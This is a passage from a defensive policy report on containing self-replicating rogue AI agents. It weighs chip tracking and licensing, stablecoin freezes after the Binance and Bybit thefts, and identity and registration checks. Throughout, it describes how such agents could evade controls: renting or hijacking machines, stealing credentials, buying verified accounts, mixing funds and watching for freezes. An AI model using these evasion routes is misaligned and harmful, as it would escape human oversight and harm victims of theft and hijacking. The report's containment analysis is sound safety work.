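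Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which would give owners time to move chips before an inspector arrives. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible and applies to smuggling in general. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, which is long compared with the doubling times considered above.

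The semiconductor industry's trade group called chip tracking "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could track chips. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, but on 30 November it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, on their servers. The software estimates where chips are from network delays and chip data, and on the two newest chip generations it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

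TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia's software for monitoring where its GPUs are running covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is probably only 1 or 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power, based on Epoch AI's January total. The article adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing the software. Nvidia also cannot use it to disable a chip, which *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* describes as a deliberate choice to avoid fears of a manufacturer's kill switch.

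In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Knowing where high-end chips are is central to the plan. They compare chips to uranium, whose supply governments learned to control. They consider adding location features to chips a well-defined technical task. They think it is much harder to enforce export controls, confirm that owners have really scrapped old chips and validate know-your-customer (KYC) information, because these tasks depend on people and institutions that keep changing.

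The comparison with uranium is less helpful for rogue agents than for smugglers, because an agent can rent a chip without moving it. An inspector would find the chip in the right place, with a known owner. Location checks would still make it harder to run unregistered data centres, where agents might be able to rent hardware without being questioned.

### Checking what a chip does, and licensing it

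A data-centre operator can monitor workloads by measuring a chip's power use, memory traffic and communication with other chips, without reading the customer's data. Training a large model keeps many chips exchanging data for long periods, while a small model answering requests can run on one or two. These measurements might therefore reveal an unauthorised training run.

They would be much worse at revealing a rogue agent. An agent running Qwen to commit fraud would use the chip in much the same way as a business running Qwen to answer customers. To tell them apart, the operator would probably have to inspect the programs or the text, which could intrude on customers' privacy and which the operator might not want to do. Software could do this, but an agent with full control of its rented machine might switch the software off or feed it false information.

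In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate how ready various controls are. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means not even a working prototype exists. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours having the ability to halt AI development worldwide.

| Control | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
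| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres periodically | High |
| Monitoring or restricting chips at the level of the data centre | High |
| Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Tracking location through features in the chip | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting use through features in the chip | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting use through software | Low |
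| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

Nvidia's tool has since done part of what the fifth row describes, though it relies on software that the customer installs. The ratings are the researchers' preliminary estimates, and they cover the technology, not whether governments would agree to use it. Most of the controls they rate highly apply to whole data centres or to the supply of chips. Cutting off rogue agents that rent a few chips among thousands of lawful customers would require more selective controls, most of which have low ratings.

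The Center for a New American Security proposed an "operating licence" for chips, which would go further than monitoring because the issuer could stop a chip by withholding its licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but that the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them.

If licences expired unless renewed, hijacked and smuggled machines would stop without anyone having to find them, which would be a large advantage over ordinary removal. A rented chip, however, would usually have a valid licence, because a real company owns it. Withholding that licence would give defenders a stronger way to shut the chip off, but the issuer would first need to know that a rogue agent was using it. Shutting it off would also stop the owner's other work on the chip.

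Chips made before a licensing scheme began would also keep working. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip needed a licence from the start of such a period, the old ones would make up only a tenth of the total by the end. But the January stock of about 15 million H100 equivalents could still run 7.5 million copies of a model that needs two H100s.

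### One model and the machines that can hold it

The larger Qwen 3.6 model from the Palisade test is a reasonable example of a mid-sized open-weight model of 2026. It has 122 billion parameters. The memory it needs for its weights, in gigabytes, is roughly

parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 122 gigabytes, close to the 119 gigabytes that the file took up in the test. At 4 bits, it takes up 61 gigabytes but is somewhat less accurate. It also needs several gigabytes for the text it is processing.

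| Machine | Memory | What it can hold | Cost per hour | Who could refuse the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rented H100s | 160 GB | The 8-bit version | $5 to $8 | The cloud company or rental firm |
| One rented H100 | 80 GB | The 4-bit version | $2.50 to $4 | The cloud company, rental firm or marketplace |
| Desktop computer built for AI work | 128 GB | The 4-bit version, running more slowly | About 3 cents for electricity | The shop, before the sale; afterwards only the owner |
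| Gaming computer with a large graphics card | 32 GB | Only a smaller model, such as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen | About 10 cents for electricity | Only the owner |

The rent in the first row comes from Air and colleagues, and the rent in the second row is half that. The electricity costs assume that the desktop draws 200 watts, the gaming computer draws 600 watts and power costs 17 cents a kilowatt-hour.

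If the five largest owners managed to refuse every rogue agent, the remaining 29 per cent of the world's stock would be about 4.35 million H100 equivalents. Ten thousand copies of the 8-bit model would need 20,000 of them, or less than half of one per cent. To hold the population to a thousand copies, the other suppliers would have to keep agents from using more than about one in 2,200 of their chips.

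Complete denial therefore looks out of reach, but defenders don't need it. Suppliers only have to slow the agents until defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear. A population with a copying rate of 0.10 a day and a removal rate of 0.07 grows, but if suppliers' refusals cut the copying rate to 0.05, the population would halve about every 35 days.

However, refusing half of the agents' applications would not halve the copying rate if the agents could apply somewhere else. If each application takes an hour and only one supplier in 20 accepts, an agent still finds a machine in 20 hours on average. To slow the agents much, nearly all suppliers would have to refuse, or the first one to catch an agent would have to warn the others quickly. A shared list of payment details and login addresses would help, at least until agents learned to use new ones for every application.

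### When capable models need less hardware

Hardware controls could still have done a lot in late 2026 against a population that depended on servers, as the agents in Anthropic's October experiment did. Copies on household devices might have kept running without the servers, but defenders could have removed them without new copies replacing them.

That protection would end once a model that fits on a gaming computer can complete the sequence, which Anthropic expected by the end of the year. Millions of private owners would then control the hardware, and most would have no reason to suspect anything. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers from their controls unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous uses need very little computing power. Capable open-weight models that run at home would meet both conditions. The paper's remaining options are to limit sales of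 consumer computers or require monitoring on some of them, and neither would do much about the machines people already own.

Even when controls on data centres could no longer eradicate the agents, they would still limit the agents to weaker models, which could help with long-term suppression.

Researchers could measure how far this change has gone. They could test each new open-weight model on progressively cheaper machines and record the cheapest one on which it completes the whole replication sequence, preferably against targets with ordinary defences. To test suppliers, they could try to rent AI chips under test identities from a broad sample of firms and marketplaces, with senior managers' prior agreement, and record how many refuse. They would also need to know what share of rentable capacity each firm holds, since a lax firm matters more if it has more machines.

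The most useful measurement would be how long an agent takes to get a new machine after a supplier cuts it off. If it takes weeks, refusals by suppliers could make a growing population shrink, but if it takes an hour, closing accounts would do little more than make the agents move.

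## Whether their money could be traced, frozen and seized

A rogue agent that loses a rented machine needs money to rent another. If defenders could take that money away, they might stop agents whose machines they had never found. Agents would probably keep much of their money in cryptocurrency, because anyone can create a wallet with free software and no proof of identity. Most of the evidence on freezing cryptocurrency comes from thefts by people, especially North Korean hackers, who differ from rogue agents in several ways.

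### How cryptocurrency moves and who can stop it

A blockchain is a ledger of transfers maintained by many independent computers. On a public blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, anyone can see the sending address, receiving address, amount and time of every transfer. Each address has a private key, a secret number that lets anyone who knows it spend what the address holds. To make a payment, the holder signs an instruction with the key and sends it to the network, where the computers check it and add the transfer to the ledger. The ledger contains no names, so investigators can often see where money went without knowing who sent it.

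Unlike bitcoin or ether (Ethereum's own currency), a stablecoin has an issuer, which promises to keep each token at a fixed value, normally one US dollar, and holds reserves to back the promise. The two largest stablecoins are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle.

Four kinds of company can intervene:

- A stablecoin issuer can block any address that holds its tokens.
- An exchange, which trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money, can freeze a customer's account or refuse deposits from suspicious addresses. Most large exchanges also check who their customers are.
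- A payment processor, which handles card payments for businesses, can reject a payment or stop serving a business.
- A bank can freeze an account and report it to the authorities.

An agent that earns USDT and rents servers from a firm that accepts USDT might need no financial company other than Tether. If it has to pay a cloud company by card, it also needs an exchange, a bank or a person willing to pay on its behalf.

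### The steps of a freeze

The 29 October 2026 theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, shows how the process works. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) puts the loss at about $6.36 billion and attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denied involvement.

1. **Flagging.** A victim, an analysis firm or the police identify an address that holds suspicious money. Two days after the theft, the FBI published 628 such addresses and urged companies to block transactions linked to them, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026).
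2. **Clustering.** Analysts look for other addresses with the same owner. A single bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and someone has to sign for each, so those addresses probably belong together. Shared sources of money are another clue. The analysis firm Chainalysis linked the Binance theft to North Korea after seeing the thieves combine the money with the proceeds of an earlier theft.
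3. **Request or order.** Investigators ask the issuer to act, or get a court order. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* describes Tether as working proactively with police and analysis firms, while Circle waits for court orders or sanctions.
4. **Blocking.** The issuer adds the address to a blacklist in the token's program, and the address can no longer send that token. It can still receive the token, as BlockSec (2026) points out, but anything that arrives is stuck too.
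5. **Seizure.** The government asks a court for ownership of the money. The issuer can then destroy the frozen tokens and create replacements for the victim or the authorities.

Speed matters at the fourth step because the thief can read the ledger too. When the US Treasury plans to sanction an address, it tells the issuer beforehand so that the owner can't move the money between the announcement and the freeze, according to Spark's *Stablecoin Blacklisting* (2026). The owner may still see the freeze coming, because Tether's staff approve it through entries on the public blockchain. BlockSec's *$1.26 Billion Frozen* warns that sophisticated criminals watch for these entries and try to move the money before the freeze takes effect. A rogue agent could watch for them all day at almost no cost.

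Seizure is much slower. By 12 November, US authorities had court permission to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the Binance money. Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) explains that a judge normally decides later who has a legitimate claim to such funds. On 23 November, the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a claim for $1.1 billion. The delay hardly matters for stopping a rogue agent, because the agent can't pay its rent with blocked tokens while a court decides who owns them.

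### How much issuers freeze, and how fast

Tether said it had frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total by the end of October 2026, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). The figure is plausible, since BlockSec had already counted $5.69 billion frozen across 9,597 addresses in blockchain records in July. BlockSec found about ten new freezes a day.

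From 2023 to 2025, Circle froze $109 million at 372 addresses, while Tether froze about $3.3 billion at 7,268, according to Batycka's *Tether freezes 30x more value than Circle as stablecoin blacklists surge*.

Tether and Circle both responded quickly to the Binance theft. The thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes, starting at 20:05 UTC. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze 971 million USDT at 21:01, 37 minutes after the largest transfer, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. Tether claims to have frozen more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes of the incident, which is hard to reconcile with those times.

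Circle has been slower in other cases, according to allegations described in CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*, which concern 15 thefts since 2022 totalling $420 million. It has also blocked people who had done nothing wrong. In March 2026 it froze 16 addresses under a sealed civil court order, and one belonged to a public service for moving tokens between two blockchains. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026) reports that all USDC withdrawals through that service to Ethereum stopped, although its thousands of users had no connection to the case. Freezing addresses on weaker evidence, as defenders might want to do with suspected agents, would cause more mistakes like this.

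### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, an American law on stablecoins intended for payments, was signed on 18 July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027 at the latest. It requires issuers to keep the technical ability to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy their tokens or to prevent transfers, according to the *GENIUS Act Summary* (2025). Issuers also count as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. According to a Senate Banking Committee fact sheet written before the bill passed, the duty to be able to freeze tokens would extend to foreign issuers whose tokens trade in the United States, which matters because Tether is based in El Salvador.

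The Act therefore makes it harder for an issuer to sell a token to Americans and then say it cannot freeze that token. But somebody still has to obtain an order. The U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27* defines such orders as final and valid ones from a court or an authorised federal agency, and the text the Senate passed requires each order to identify the tokens or accounts "with reasonable particularity". An order to freeze whatever rogue agents own would probably be too vague. Investigators would have to find the addresses first, and an agent can create a new one in a fraction of a second.

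Mondaq's *Federal Stablecoin Legislation Poised to Implement Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Payment Stablecoins* notes that the stablecoin bill would not prohibit direct transfers between two individuals, for their own lawful purposes, without an intermediary. A rogue agent is not an individual, so the exception would not protect it, but a direct payment involves no company that might notice it.

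### The Bybit theft

In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, nearly all of it in ether. Within a week the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking operation. Weeks after the theft, companies had frozen only about $43 million, roughly 3% of the stolen money.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published a fuller count on 20 March, which Digital Money Box's *Bybit* reproduces. He used a total of $1.4 billion, so the dollar amounts below are percentages of that sum.

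| State of the money on 20 March 2025 | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable but not frozen | 88.87% | $1,244 million |
| Lost to tracing | 7.59% | $106 million |
| Frozen | 3.54% | $50 million |

By then the thieves had turned 86 per cent of the ether into 12,836 bitcoin and spread it over 9,117 wallets, an average of 1.41 each. Analysts could still follow most of the money, but neither currency has an issuer who could freeze it, so they had to wait for it to reach a company that would. Meanwhile the thieves kept passing it through mixers, services that combine many people's money to hide where it came from. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* later reported that more than $868 million could no longer be traced.

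Companies stopped about 42 per cent of the money stolen from Binance, compared with 3 per cent for Bybit. Novaknown attributes the difference to the type of assets stolen rather than a better response, because much of the Binance money was in stablecoins. This is probably right, since Tether and Circle could not have blocked the ether stolen from Bybit in 2025 even if they had reacted just as quickly.

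The Binance thieves sold about 325 million USDT for ether at prices more than 10 per cent above the market rate because Tether could freeze their USDT. In all, they lost about $119 million on bad prices. In late November, $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

### Money that is hard to freeze

An asset is hard to freeze when no person or company can override its owner's key. Some apparently independent networks have such an override, though Bitcoin does not. A committee with emergency powers over Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, forced about $30 million out of the Binance thieves' wallet.

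Other tools make money hard to trace. Some currencies hide the addresses and amounts in each transfer. In a coinjoin, several people combine their bitcoin payments into one transaction, so tracers can't assume that all the sending addresses share an owner. The analysis firm Elliptic found that $149 million of the Binance money had gone into coinjoins. These tools also have lawful uses, since a public ledger otherwise lets anyone who knows a person's address see what they earn and spend.

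Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, became the main legal test of whether governments can block such a service. Users pay a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address, using a mathematical proof that they made one of the deposits, which doesn't reveal which one. Programs on the blockchain run the pool, and in 2020 the developers gave up the power to change the core ones.

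The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers and others had laundered money through it. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use. Several users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law allowed the Treasury to block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest, and the court held that programs nobody can own, control or change are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

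Prosecutors had more success against Tornado Cash's developers. A Dutch court convicted one, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024. In August 2025 an American jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. The programs kept running throughout. TRM Labs found that small withdrawals from Tornado Cash had funded a wallet used in the Binance attack, according to Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*.

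The ruling would not protect a rogue agent's money, because coins at an address are property even if the mixer's programs are not. But it shows that a law written for people and their property may not cover software that runs without an owner.

### What is different about a rogue agent

Police who trace stolen money hope to find someone to arrest. An arrest can stop a whole operation, produce the private keys and frighten others. A rogue agent cannot be arrested, although people who help it could be. Seizing the money does not require a defendant in the United States, because in a civil forfeiture case the government sues the property itself. The case might even be easier than usual, because an agent could not appear in court to claim the money.

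The government would still need a legal reason to take the money. Theft would provide one, but an agent might instead earn money by translating documents or writing code for satisfied customers. Nobody would report a theft, so the process would not get past the first step. Prosecutors might argue that the agent got its accounts by deception, but courts have not settled how fraud law applies to a program that nobody controls. A law against paying rogue agents, like the one in Ånestrand's scenario, would give prosecutors a clearer case.

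The amounts would also be small. One copy of the larger Palisade model costs $120 to $192 a day to run on rented chips, so a wallet with a month's rent would hold roughly $3,600 to $5,800. Tether's freezes from 2023 to 2025 averaged about $450,000 per address, around a hundred times as much. If ten thousand copies each had their own wallet, blocking the wallets at Tether's recent rate of ten a day would take nearly three years, even if Tether froze nothing else and no new copies appeared. Issuers could block addresses far faster, but investigators would have to gather evidence on each one.

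Agents could reduce this protection by pooling their money. If a thousand copies depended on one wallet, a single freeze could leave them all unable to pay.

Investigators would have a better opportunity when an agent pays ordinary suppliers. An agent needs chips to run on, so sooner or later it has to pay a company that owns them. Investigators could learn the cryptocurrency addresses where rental firms receive payment, then trace the payments back to the wallets that sent them. Most of those wallets would belong to lawful customers, but one connected to a known rogue agent would stand out. Suppliers would also have a reason to cooperate, because an exchange might refuse money that came from a flagged address.

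New copies might leave a trail too. A copy that starts on a rented machine needs money for its first bills, and if its parent sends the money directly, the ledger permanently records the link between them. Investigators could use these links to work out which agent made which copy and how fast the population was growing, even if they never froze any funds. An agent could hide the link by sending the money through a mixer, but it would pay a fee and the transfer would take longer.

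### Agents that steal their computing power

Agents on hijacked machines need hardly any money, because the machines' owners pay the running costs. This is the most serious objection to relying on freezing funds. An agent might still spend money on telephone numbers, online accounts or human help, but it could go without these for a long time. It could also steal the passwords and keys that give access to paid services.

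Freezing money would work mainly against agents that rent computing power. If it worked well, agents that steal computing power would make up more of the surviving population. These survivors would probably have to run smaller, less capable models, which would help defenders somewhat. But they would also have no suppliers who might report them and no payments to trace.

### Starving the population or taxing it

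Freezes starve a population if copies stop running because they can't pay. They only tax it if the agents lose some income but carry on. A simple model shows how one can turn into the other. Suppose each copy earns y dollars a day and pays k dollars a day to run, that freezes take a share f of its income, and that a new copy costs s dollars to set up. If agents spend everything left over on new copies, the copying rate is

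b = ((1 − f) × y − k) / s

Take invented values of $300 for y, $150 for k and $1,500 for s.

| Share of income frozen | Copying rate per day | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Doubles about every week |
| 3.5%, as with Bybit | 0.093 | Doubles about every seven and a half days |
| 42%, as with Binance | 0.016 | Doubles about every 43 days |
| 50% | 0 | Copies can pay their bills but not reproduce |
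| More than 50% | Below 0 | Copies run out of money |

How much income the agents can lose before they stop growing depends mostly on their profit margin. If competition from lawful AI companies cut each copy's income to $160 a day, losing a little over 6 per cent of it would stop growth. The model does not apply to agents on stolen machines, because k is close to zero and copying needs no money.

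Freezing only part of the agents' income could still help defenders. If 42 per cent were frozen, defenders would need to remove only about 1.6 per cent of the copies each day to stop the population growing, instead of 10 per cent. However, the Binance figure of 42 per cent comes from one enormous theft that the whole industry was watching. Freezing the same share of thousands of small, regular incomes would be much harder.

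North Korea's record suggests that freezing funds takes a share of the stolen money without stopping the thefts. TRM Labs counts $7.4 billion in thefts in 2026. Subtracting the $2.7 billion that companies froze after the Binance attack leaves about $4.7 billion, more than double the roughly $2 billion that Elliptic had linked to the country by early October 2025, though the two firms may count differently. North Korea also has a government and human launderers to support its hackers, and agents with neither might cope less well with freezes.

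To test whether freezing wallets was shutting down rogue agents, defenders could block known wallets in randomly chosen groups, a few weeks apart. If the agents needed the money, copies that relied on the first group of wallets would stop as their prepaid rent ran out, while the others kept running. Defenders should also find unpaid bills in logs from captured machines, dated shortly before the copies shut down. If the same agents soon reappeared with new wallets or moved to hijacked machines, the freezes would have cost them money without reducing their number.

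## Whether identity checks could keep them off online services

Freezing a wallet or closing a rental achieves little if the agent can open a new account an hour later. Identity checks could make that harder by requiring proof that a rogue agent doesn't have. Most of the evidence on how well they work comes from people who run fake accounts, and several of the newer schemes have been used little or not at all outside trials.

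### The accounts an agent needs

Practice varies between companies and countries, but these checks are common:

| Account | Why an agent would want it | Common check at sign-up | What may raise suspicion later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | To receive confirmation messages | A puzzle for deterring bots, sometimes a phone number | Bulk messages, odd logins |
| Telephone number | To receive one-time codes | Anything from nothing to photo ID, depending on the country | Complaints, unusual traffic |
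| Cloud computing | To rent machines | Email, phone number and payment card | Unpaid bills, reports of attacks |
| Payment | To pay and be paid | Legal name and an identity document, often with a live photo | Transfers that look like fraud |
| Code hosting | To store programs and instructions | An email address, sometimes a puzzle | Reports of malware |

Many services treat a working phone number as a sign that the customer is genuine, so a weak identity check by the phone company makes the checks on every account that relies on the number less reliable.

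*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes weaknesses in all the usual checks. AI systems can solve the puzzles meant to block bots. One person can get several email addresses and phone numbers, so these don't show that each account belongs to a different person. A selfie with a driving licence is becoming less reliable, because AI can produce convincing images of both. Companies can also watch how an account behaves after sign-up, but Adler and colleagues expect agents to get better at imitating ordinary users.

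### Three things a service could ask for

A service could ask for a customer's legal identity, proof that the customer is human, or proof that an agent has a responsible owner.

Digital identity wallets prove legal identity more reliably than a photo of a document. A government checks who somebody is and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a service asks for a name or an age, the person approves the request, and the service checks the government's signature. A fake picture of a passport fails this check because it has no valid signature. The European Union's wallet lets users choose which details to reveal each time.

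A personhood credential proves only that its holder is a real person. The issuer might check a passport or ask people to appear in person, and it gives each person at most one credential. The holder can then use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A service learns that the person holds a valid credential and hasn't already used it there, but not who they are. The person has a different pseudonym at every service, so companies can't use the credential to link that person's accounts. Adler and colleagues base the idea on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

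Registration is for agents that disclose that they are agents. A name that an agent gives itself isn't enough to identify its owner. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical intruder that appears in a network's logs as a version of Claude. That name would not show whether Anthropic or someone else had sent it. A registered agent instead carries a credential that links it to an owner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that such credentials cover only specified activities, expire after a set time and be impossible for the agent to pass on.

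The most detailed scheme is Chinese. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe how it works:

1. The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person once, including by a face scan. It sends the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number without the person's name.
2. The person links each of their agents to that reference, and the center issues a credential for the agent.
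3. When a service requires it, the agent presents a fresh proof with each request. The service keeps the proof but doesn't learn who owns the agent.
4. To trace an agent, a legal authority gets the reference number from the center, then takes it to the ministry to get the name.

He and his colleagues work for organisations involved in the scheme. They wrote their paper before the launch, which the builders planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it includes no results from real use. Registration was also voluntary, so only services that required a credential would shut out an unregistered agent.

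Other countries are at earlier stages. Estonia plans to give agents their own ID numbers so that people can grant them limited powers without handing over their whole digital identity (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). In the United States, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a government project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In August an American intelligence official said that federal agencies had no unified system for identifying agents (PYMNTS, 2026, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*).

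Registration alone can't keep rogue agents out, because an unregistered agent can claim to be a human customer. Requiring proof of personhood would stop this, but it would also lock out the lawful agents that many people want to use. A service would probably need both, letting people in with proof of personhood and agents in with registration. The company World already combines the two. According to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*, it issues personhood credentials based on iris scans and lets people delegate them to agents, so a website can tell that a unique human is behind each agent.

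### Tests of whether agents can pass

The RepliBench tests include simulated know-your-customer checks. In the original 2025 paper, models struggled with these checks, although they could already rent cloud machines in the tests.

Models have since improved at replication tasks in general. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups of RepliBench tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, the stages at which an agent would meet most identity checks. But those scores also include other tasks, so they don't show how often a model got past an identity check. The tasks are also simplified, and the institute thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully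 in real conditions at that time.

### The price of a verified account

An agent might not need to pass a check at all if it can buy an account from someone who has. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, tracked what sellers charge for text-message verification, in which a service sends a code to a phone number before it opens an account. It covered more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

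| Country of the phone number | Average price | Ten thousand accounts at that price |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

Renting chips for ten thousand copies of the larger Palisade model costs $50,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even at Japanese prices, buying an account for every copy would cost less than an hour's rent. Large purchases might push prices up. In the month before national elections, when demand probably rises, verifications cost 12 per cent more for Telegram and 15 per cent more for WhatsApp. But an increase of that size would make little difference to an agent, and sellers list millions of verifications for Britain and the United States.

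Paid verification doesn't always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large seller and more than 90 per cent with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, since many platforms now recognise and block the kind that businesses buy in bulk. The prices cover only verification by text message. A bank account that requires an identity document would be harder to get, but the study doesn't show how much harder.

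The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules, but it is hard to separate the two causes by comparing countries. The effect of a rule is clearer in Russia, where sellers stopped offering Russian verifications in September 2025, after the country banned people from registering accounts for others. However, sellers based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries. A national rule can therefore remove one source of accounts, but it won't keep agents off a service that accepts numbers from anywhere.

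### People who lend or sell their identity

A real person could pass any of these checks and then hand the account to an agent. He and colleagues point out that every real-name registration system has produced a black market in verified accounts, and they expect their own system to do the same. Tracing such an account would lead to someone who took a small payment and may know nothing about the agent.

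Adler and colleagues' answer is to limit how many accounts each person can have. If n copies each need an account, every credential allows L accounts at a service, and each person can get credentials from I issuers that the service accepts, the number of people the agents must recruit is at least

n / (L × I)

If there were one issuer and each credential allowed three accounts, ten thousand copies would need 3,334 people, and about as many again to double their number. Recruiting that many people is risky. If each had a one in a thousand chance of reporting the arrangement in a given month, there would be a 96 per cent chance of at least one report that month. Investigators who looked into that report might find only three accounts, though, unless payments or shared machines led them to the others.

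Protecting privacy weakens the limit somewhat. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution controls who can prove they are human, but one person could then get a credential from each. With four issuers, the agents would need only 834 people. A service would also have to limit what each account can do, because otherwise a thousand copies could run on machines rented through one cloud account.

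Limiting the number of registered agents is harder, since one lawful user might want dozens. In the Chinese scheme, agents that a registered agent starts can share its credential, and a service can't tell which of them made a request. A growing group of copies sharing a credential would therefore be hard to count, but cancelling that credential would block each of them at its next checked request.

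### Accounts taken over after the check

An agent that steals an account doesn't have to pass the identity checks its owner passed at sign-up. The agents in the Hugging Face incident made a lot of progress using stolen passwords and keys, and stricter checks on new customers would not have prevented that. Registration has the same gap, because He and colleagues assume that nobody has broken into the owner's computer. A self-hosted agent that spreads by hacking would break into such computers.

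Repeating identity checks can limit how long a stolen account is useful. Suppose every account holder has to prove who they are every 30 days, and agents steal accounts at random points in that period. A stolen account works for 15 days on average. If each copy of an agent depends on one account and makes 0.10 new copies a day, it produces an average of 1.5 copies before it loses its account, so the population still grows. With a check every seven days, the average falls to 3.5 days and 0.35 copies, so the population shrinks.

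Relying on repeated identity checks to keep an agent off a service assumes that the account's owner will pass the next check and the agent won't. It also assumes that an agent that loses one stolen account can't steal another, which is optimistic. Repeated checks work better against theft than against lending, because someone who had rented out their identity could come back each week and pass the check again.

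Honest customers would have to pass 52 checks a year under the weekly rule. A service could reserve the frequent checks for risky actions, such as renting AI chips or creating new login keys. The Chinese scheme avoids most of the inconvenience by having the software prove its registration with each request, so owners don't have to take part. But the request shows only that the software still holds the credential, which an intruder might also hold.

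### Privacy and people without documents

These schemes would affect everyone who uses the services. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues. Refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. If cloud, email and payment companies all required a credential, people without one could lose access to much of the internet.

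Anonymity protects people who criticise governments or employers. A legal identity check gives the service a record that it can leak or that a court can demand. Personhood credentials avoid this, but a hostile government could still refuse to issue them to dissidents, and people might speak less freely if they didn't trust the credentials to be private.

Better privacy also makes investigations harder. A service can ban the holder of a personhood credential without knowing who they are, but the police can't use the credential to find that person. The Chinese scheme hides owners from companies but lets the state identify them. He and colleagues acknowledge that no technical safeguard stops a government that can compel both agencies from identifying people improperly, and that the system doesn't tell people when they have been identified. Whether this compromise is reasonable depends more on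 the courts that supervise the government than on the system's design.

### Stopping the population, slowing it or tracing it

Identity checks probably can't eradicate a population of rogue agents. Agents on hijacked machines may need no new accounts, and a single surviving copy can get by with one stolen or borrowed account. Checks have a better chance of slowing the population's growth, because ten thousand copies that rent their machines need many accounts, and so a steady supply of people to lend them or victims to steal them from. Checks would be most effective against API-dependent agents, which always need an account with a model company.

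Registration might help most in the first days after an escape. An agent that had been working lawfully would already have a credential, and services would have records of where it was used. Investigators could ask the agent's owner what model it ran on and what systems it could access. But an agent that broke into a computer wouldn't present its credential there, so registration would not have shown Hugging Face who was attacking it. Finding the owner also wouldn't settle who must pay for the damage. As of April 2026, no jurisdiction had set liability rules for autonomous agents, according to *AI Identity* (2026).

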